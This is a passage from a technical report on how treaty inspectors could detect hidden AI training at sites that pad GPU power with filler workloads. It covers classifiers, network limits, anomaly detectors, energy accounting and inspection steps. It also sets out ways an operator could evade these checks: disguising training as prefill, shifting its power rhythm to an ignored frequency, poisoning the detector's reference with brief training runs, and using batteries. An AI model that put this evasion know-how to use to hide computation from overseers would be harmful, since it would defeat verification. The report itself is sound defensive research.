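Filler does not reduce the exchange of gradients. Scher and Thiergart propose restricting this exchange by dividing a site into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between them. Text inference could continue, but a large training run could not combine its gradients efficiently. Inspectors could check the cabling and watch it with cameras, without seeing the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart think such limits would be harder to defeat than tests based on power or utilization.

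Training sends far more network traffic than inference. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of gradients at two bytes each, and each replica has to send at least that much in an ordinary all-reduce. If an iteration took ten seconds, that would be 14 GB per second. An inference replica that handled 10,000 tokens per second, counting both prompts and answers, would need about 40 kilobytes per second at four bytes per token. Training would need about 350,000 times as much bandwidth.

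Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could make the limits ineffective, because some methods let groups of chips train mostly on their own and exchange results less often. If the groups exchanged results 500 times less often, training would still need about 700 times as much bandwidth as the text. A strict enough limit might therefore still work, but it would leave little room for images or video, which they also list as a drawback. Compressing the exchanged data would further reduce the bandwidth training needs.

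### Why prefill is the hard case

Prefill and the first part of a training iteration are both forward passes over many tokens at once. Both consist largely of big matrix multiplications and can bring a GPU close to its power limit. Clock speed is unlikely to distinguish them either. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* reports that an H200 with a 600 W limit ran its matrix multiplications at 1.5–1.6 GHz in prefill and about 1.83 GHz in decode. Training under the same limit should also run at the lower prefill speeds, because the power limit restricts it in the same way.

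Unlike training, prefill has no backward pass, parameter update or gradient exchange. The update and the exchange appear on a power trace mainly as dips, which filler may hide. An operator who wanted to pass off a filled training job as inference would therefore find it more convenient to declare the job as prefill than as decode. The claim would also be plausible, since some operators run prefill on its own pool of servers.

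In November 2026, Kimpson tested how well existing classifiers handle honest prefill. He rebuilt two classifiers from recordings Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One was trained only on recordings of ordinary workloads, and the other also on recordings of disguised training. He then applied both to five-second recordings of an H200's supply current, including some from three runs in which hidden training shared the GPU with inference.

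| Workload | Flagged as training by the classifier that learned from ordinary workloads | Flagged by the classifier that also learned from disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Honest decode | 0% | 0% |
| Honest prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Two of the hidden training runs | 100% | 100% |
| The third hidden training run | 0% | 100% |

Neither classifier would be usable at a site that declares prefill, because one would raise false alarms constantly and the other would miss a training run completely. Even the 2.4% false-alarm rate would produce about 400 false alarms per GPU per day if it applied to every five-second window. The classifiers probably differ because disguised training has weaker dips than ordinary training, so a classifier that learns to recognise it may treat any steady matrix multiplication as training.

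Kimpson fitted a third classifier to new recordings from the same GPU and probe, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, but it did worse. With its alarm threshold set on decode and idle recordings, it flagged all the honest prefill but only 0.6% of the hidden run that one of the published classifiers had missed. Recording on the right hardware was therefore not enough to solve the problem.

These results come from one small model with 168 million parameters and a single prefill run of about 14 minutes, so 2.4% is only four windows. Kimpson's recordings also lacked a filter that Gargiulo and Kulp's had, and his version of their method reached 91% accuracy on their data instead of 97%. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The disagreement still matters because both classifiers had passed a basic check on Kimpson's recordings. They flagged ordinary training and mostly accepted the declared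 work, which contained far more decode than prefill.

Kimpson did not test filler. A filled training job should have shallower power dips, so the classifier trained only on ordinary workloads might miss it. The other classifier would probably flag it, but it flags genuine prefill just as reliably, so a verifier could learn nothing from the alarm.

Traffic between machines also distinguishes training from inference less clearly when prefill runs in a separate pool. The pool has to send each prompt's intermediate results to the machines that run decode. For Llama 3 70B, these are about 0.33 MB per token at 16-bit precision. A replica that read 10,000 prompt tokens per second would send 3.3 GB per second, about a quarter of the 14 GB per second in the gradient example. A site that limits traffic between pods would have to keep prefill and decode in the same pod, or set the limit too loose to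 rule out training.

The traffic should still differ in direction, because prefill results go one way, to machines that then produce answers, while training replicas exchange data in both directions. For a model whose layers sit on different chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest a related restriction in which the network blocks the return path, since inference only needs data to flow forward through the layers. They expect this to require custom equipment and do not know how easily an operator could get around it.

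### Inference that looks like training

Kimpson and colleagues also tested whether permitted work could set off a detector. They simulated a site meter and trained three decision rules, each of which separated ordinary training from irregular inference perfectly. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, they then applied the rules to five kinds of work that train no model:

- inference whose load rose and fell at a steady 0.9 Hz
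- a repeating program unrelated to AI, with a cycle shaped like that of training
- a power controller that cycled at 0.4 Hz
- a job that calculated gradients but never used them
- a job that performed every step of training and discarded the updated model

Every rule flagged each of these jobs in at least 97% of recordings, so the 1% false-alarm rate applied only to inference without a rhythm. The last job matches real training in every phase, so no analysis of the power trace could tell the two apart.

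Inference can also draw power in a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues note that a prefill pool under steady load, or batch work such as bulk evaluation, may repeat synchronized forward passes and data transfers. They also found a real cycle at 0.31–0.45 Hz in recordings of one A100, caused by the card's own power management. That cycle should matter less at a large site. If each card's controller runs independently, the cycle's strength relative to the spectral line from synchronized training would be about 220 times lower across 50,000 GPUs than on a single card.

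A verifier could keep a list of the known harmless rhythms at each site and ignore them, as physicists do with instrument noise when they search for gravitational waves. Kimpson and colleagues warn that an operator who knew the list could move a training run's rhythm to one of the ignored frequencies. For batch inference, a safer check would be to measure on the network whether the replicas exchange gradients.

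## How to inspect a site that runs filler

An inspector at a site that runs filler may only need to check whether the chips are doing the work the operator declared, rather than recognise every possible form of training. Scher and Thiergart discussed recording each permitted workload in advance and investigating any later activity that does not match. In November 2026, Kimpson tested this idea on a single GPU, and his results are the best available basis for an inspection procedure.

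### Comparing a GPU with recordings of its declared work

Kimpson used the same H200 and 168-million-parameter model as in his tests of existing classifiers, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idling. Other recordings contained undisguised training, training he had disguised in five ways, and programs unrelated to AI. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each window, which he adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's.

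The detector learned only from reference recordings of declared work, which have two parts. The first, called the fit, contains 680 windows for training an isolation forest. This method repeatedly splits the windows at random values of their features. Unusual windows end up alone after only a few splits, which gives them high scores. The second part, the threshold set, contains 340 windows from another day. Kimpson set the threshold for flagging a window at the score that 5% of these windows exceed. The detector raises an alarm when it has flagged three of five successive windows.

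The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of disguised training. Kimpson also hid bursts of training, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The detector caught all 188 bursts that he scored. When a burst set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3 seconds. Another 47 bursts began while an alarm was already on.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time. With so little decode to test on, the true rate during decode could be as high as six false alarms an hour, and the test day included no prefill. The margin was also thin, with declared windows scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and training and unrelated programs scoring between 0.66 and 0.71.

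### Loud and silent failures

The detector depends entirely on its reference, which the verifier has to record on hardware that the operator controls. Kimpson calls a failure loud if the detector raises alarms on declared work, because the verifier can then tell that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the detector misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work.

| Contents of the reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
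|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle in the fit; decode and idle in the threshold set | All 188 bursts caught | One false alarm | None |
| Only decode in both parts | Alarm already on when 164 of the 188 bursts began | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Only decode in the fit; decode and idle in the threshold set | All 188 bursts missed | No alarms | Silent |
| As in the first row, plus 18 windows of training in the threshold set | One disguised run missed completely | No sign of trouble | Silent |
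| As in the first row, plus 50 windows of training in the fit | Full fine-tuning missed completely | No sign of trouble | Silent |

The third row could result from an honest mistake. The isolation forest was fitted without any idle windows, so it gave them high scores. Idle windows made up half of the data used to set the threshold, so their scores pushed the threshold above those of AI training.

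The last two rows show what an operator could achieve by training while the verifier was recording. Eighteen training windows, only 90 seconds in total, made up just over 5% of the enlarged threshold set. Because the threshold is the score that 5% of the set exceeds, it rose to the level of the training windows. Including fifty training windows, or about four minutes, in the data used to fit the detector was enough to make it classify full fine-tuning as normal, although it still caught a lighter form of fine-tuning.

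The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't prove that a site is compliant, or even that the detector works. The verifier can test the detector by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. This test would expose the mistake in the third row, where the detector flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It would not expose the 18 missed windows in the fourth row, because that detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed only a run that shared the GPU with inference. Kimpson concludes that the test has to use training that resembles declared work as closely as a hidden run might.

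### What filler would do to the detector

None of Kimpson's recordings contained filler, so its effects on the detector are predictions.

Undeclared filler should raise an alarm, because it differs from the declared work. The closest evidence comes from the programs unrelated to AI, which included large matrix multiplications like those in most filler. The detector was in alarm for 99.8% of the time they ran. However, these programs ran alone on the GPU, whereas filler runs in short gaps and might change a five-second window much less. An alarm would show only that the GPU was doing something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

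Declared filler carries the opposite risk, that hidden training might pass more easily. Once the verifier accepts filler into the reference, the detector treats bursts of dense matrix multiplication as normal. Filler that appeared only in the threshold set could raise the threshold, as idle time did. Prefill is similar work, and the detector still caught the disguised training with prefill in its fit, which is mildly reassuring. But filler might have a larger effect than prefill did, especially if an operator could choose its settings freely.

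The study's main limitation is its scale. It used one small model on one GPU, with no communication stalls, no traffic between machines and only three declared workloads. A commercial site may serve dozens of models under changing demand, and the reference would have to include every one. Kimpson did not test the detector with a larger reference or against an operator who adapts to it.

### Why one detector is not enough

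Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend building verification from several layers, so that an operator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. They describe six:

- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps that record data passing between chips
- analogue sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
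- national intelligence services

Filler mainly weakens the third layer. It doesn't change the gradients that a network tap could record. It also increases the number of people who know how the site works, because someone has to install the filler, tune it and explain any slowdown. An inspector can interview those people separately about why the site needs filler.

The layers cannot yet be used together. Baker and colleagues say that the technical ones need substantial research, and that taps covering all traffic between chips would require redesigned hardware. Precise power accounting might need a sensor on every chip; one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but they could fail if the operator relies on a small, loyal group.

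*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI treaties. Seven already include on-site inspectors, while only three include re-running declared work.

### Six steps for an inspection

Nobody has published or tested an inspection procedure for sites that run filler. The steps below combine Kimpson's advice, the work of Baker and colleagues, and engineers' reports on filler systems. Several steps rely on the same power measurements, so a corrupted reference would undermine more than one of them.

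#### 1. Have the operator declare the filler

The declaration should give the filler's name and version, the machines it runs on, its trigger settings and its target power. It should also list the GPU driver version and any power floor in the firmware. Inspectors need these details because different filler designs leave different traces, and a driver update can change how the same filler behaves.

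The signs of failure are an unlisted process beside the declared job, a program whose digital fingerprint doesn't match the declared version, and an undisclosed power floor. Engineers recalibrate filler for ordinary reasons, so the operator needs a quick way to report changes.

#### 2. Witness recordings with the filler on and off

The inspector records each declared workload with and without filler, at several levels of demand. The difference in power between the two recordings is the filler's actual power, which can replace the operator's estimate. The inspector should include both recordings in both parts of the reference, so that filler cannot raise the threshold as idle time did.

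Since 90 seconds of training can blind the detector, the operator must be unable to train during the recording. The inspector could restart the machines from verified software, supply the prompts and stay throughout. The recordings should also cover several days. When Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of one decode run, they flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days.

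Signs of failure are filler power that doesn't match the declared value, recordings that differ from day to day, and a detector that stays in alarm during declared work.

#### 3. Reconcile energy with declared work

The inspector takes the total from a trusted meter and subtracts the energy for declared work, overhead and the filler measured in step 2. An unexplained remainder could be hidden computation. Even a balanced account leaves a wide margin, as the β analysis showed, so the inspector should also account for the chips' time. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating

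chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × expected utilization),

where expected utilization is the share of the chip's peak rate that efficient software would reach. For example, 1,000 GPUs provide 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the declared work should take 21,000, the operator has to explain the other 3,000. Filler that runs only in a job's own gaps needs no extra chip-hours, so an exaggerated filler claim would not help to balance this account. The difficulty is that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, and decode is often near the low end.

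Baker and colleagues also warn that operators could inflate their declared computation with useless operations that may never run. They suggest checking the code for such padding, but filler is useless by design, so that check would not show whether it ran. The filler could instead multiply numbers generated from a seed that the verifier supplies, and save a short checksum. The verifier could then recompute a few of the results. Nobody has tested this, and the verifier would also have to specify the number format, because energy per operation varies so much with the format.

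**Signs of failure:** a remainder that persists for weeks, or declared work that takes much longer than it should.

#### 4. Compare the counters with an off-chip meter

The operator could falsify the counters, and an off-chip meter records only total power, so the inspector can check the counters against the meter by switching the filler on and off at unannounced times. The tensor-core activity shown by the counters and the power recorded by the meter should rise and fall together.

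The signs of failure are a change in power without a matching change in the counters, or the reverse, and counter readings that go missing whenever power is unusual. A firmware power floor might cause an innocent mismatch if the counters do not register it, which is another reason to record the floor in step 2.

#### 5. Re-run a sample of declared work

The operator keeps a log of prompts, answers and settings. The verifier later selects logged requests at random and repeats them on computers that both sides trust. If a share *p* of the log is false and a re-run always exposes a false entry, the verifier will find at least one false entry in *n* samples with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of finding one, the verifier needs 44 samples if 10% of the log is false and 459 if 1% is.

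Honest re-runs can produce slightly different numbers, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. According to *DiFR* (2025), this order often depends on how busy the server was. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that exact reproduction is possible on NVIDIA hardware without slowing inference. This requires the operator to record certain details of the setup and avoid floating-point atomic functions, which can let parallel threads add to a shared total in an unpredictable order. According to *DiFR*, verifiers will probably still need statistical comparisons where sites use mixed hardware and software.

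A successful re-run confirms that the operator can account for the declared answers, but it does not show what else the chips did, so the verifier also needs the accounts in step 3. To include the re-run's energy use in those accounts, the verifier must know the original clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might be able to detect that speed from the chip's emissions.

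**Signs of failure:** differences too large for rounding to explain, or log entries that the operator cannot reproduce.

#### 6. Keep testing the detector with known training

The verifier runs small training jobs on the monitored machines as tests, at unannounced times and after every change to the filler. Some of these jobs should share a GPU with declared inference, and some should run while the declared filler is on. The agreement would have to permit these tests explicitly.

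A test that raises no alarm is a sign that the detector has failed. The verifier should then treat the whole period since the last successful test as unchecked, because nobody can tell when the detector stopped working.

### A flat site that declares inference

Suppose an operator declares that a site runs a chat service. Its GPUs draw a steady 100 MW, and the operator attributes a tenth of the energy to filler. If none of that filler ran, the 10 MW could instead power about 14,000 H100s for training. At a realistic training rate of 400 trillion operations per second each, they would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough for a very large training run. Kimpson and colleagues note that a US executive order temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

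The inspector's first question should be why a chat service needs filler for stalls at all, since its replicas do not wait for one another. There are several innocent answers:

- **Large replicas.** A model spread over many machines has communication stalls of its own, and batch jobs may run many replicas in step.
- **Grid rules.** Limits on sudden changes in power apply whatever the chips are running. A network fault that cut off users could reduce demand very quickly.
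- **Shared settings.** A cloud provider may have set a power floor across the site because other customers train there.
- **Hardware protection.** The operator may want to reduce repeated heating and cooling.
- **Bookkeeping.** The filler figure may include ordinary idle power.

Filling the gaps left by falling demand would also be a legitimate use, but a tenth of the energy is probably too little to keep a chat service flat all day. To hold a site at its peak power, filler has to supply the difference whenever demand falls. Its share of total energy is therefore

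1 − (mean power without filler) / (peak power without filler).

Vercellino and colleagues simulated an inference site whose peak power was 1.52 times the mean when 60% of the servers were in use. To keep that site's power flat, filler would have to account for 34% of the total energy, or 17% with 80% of the servers in use. A 10% share would be enough only if the peak were no more than 11% above the mean. These figures are based on the highest peak in a simulated year, so a typical day would need less filler. The operator might also process documents overnight, but it would have to declare that work too, and the inspector could re-run a sample of it.

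Inspectors can also check how filler power varies with the time of day. Filler that compensates for falling demand should use the most power when the fewest requests arrive. Filler that draws a constant 10 MW would fit stalls in steady batch work better than the changing demand of a chat service.

The inspector could then ask the operator to switch off the filler in a random group of racks while those racks continue to serve users. Power should fall by the amount recorded in step 2, and the racks should answer requests at least as quickly as before. The operator would have to stagger the test, because cutting all 10 MW at once would use up the entire short-term power range that some grid companies allow. A fall in power would show only that something had stopped, since the operator could have paused a hidden training job instead. The inspector would also need the counters and network traffic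 from before the shutdown, above all to see whether replicas were exchanging gradients.

If the explanation and the measurements agree, the inspector should enter the measured filler power in the energy account, even if the operator claimed more. If they disagree, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the operator for clarification. The verifier can then take more samples at the suspicious site and, if necessary, ask for access that would normally be too intrusive, such as reading the operator's code.

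The operator could also replace the filler with batteries in the racks. The grid connection would still carry a steady load, but a meter between the batteries and the GPUs would record the original power swings. If doubts remained, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand a temporary shutdown in extreme cases. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat switching the hardware off as a last resort. A shutdown would be very expensive for a company with paying users, so an honest operator would have good reason to accept the extra meter first.
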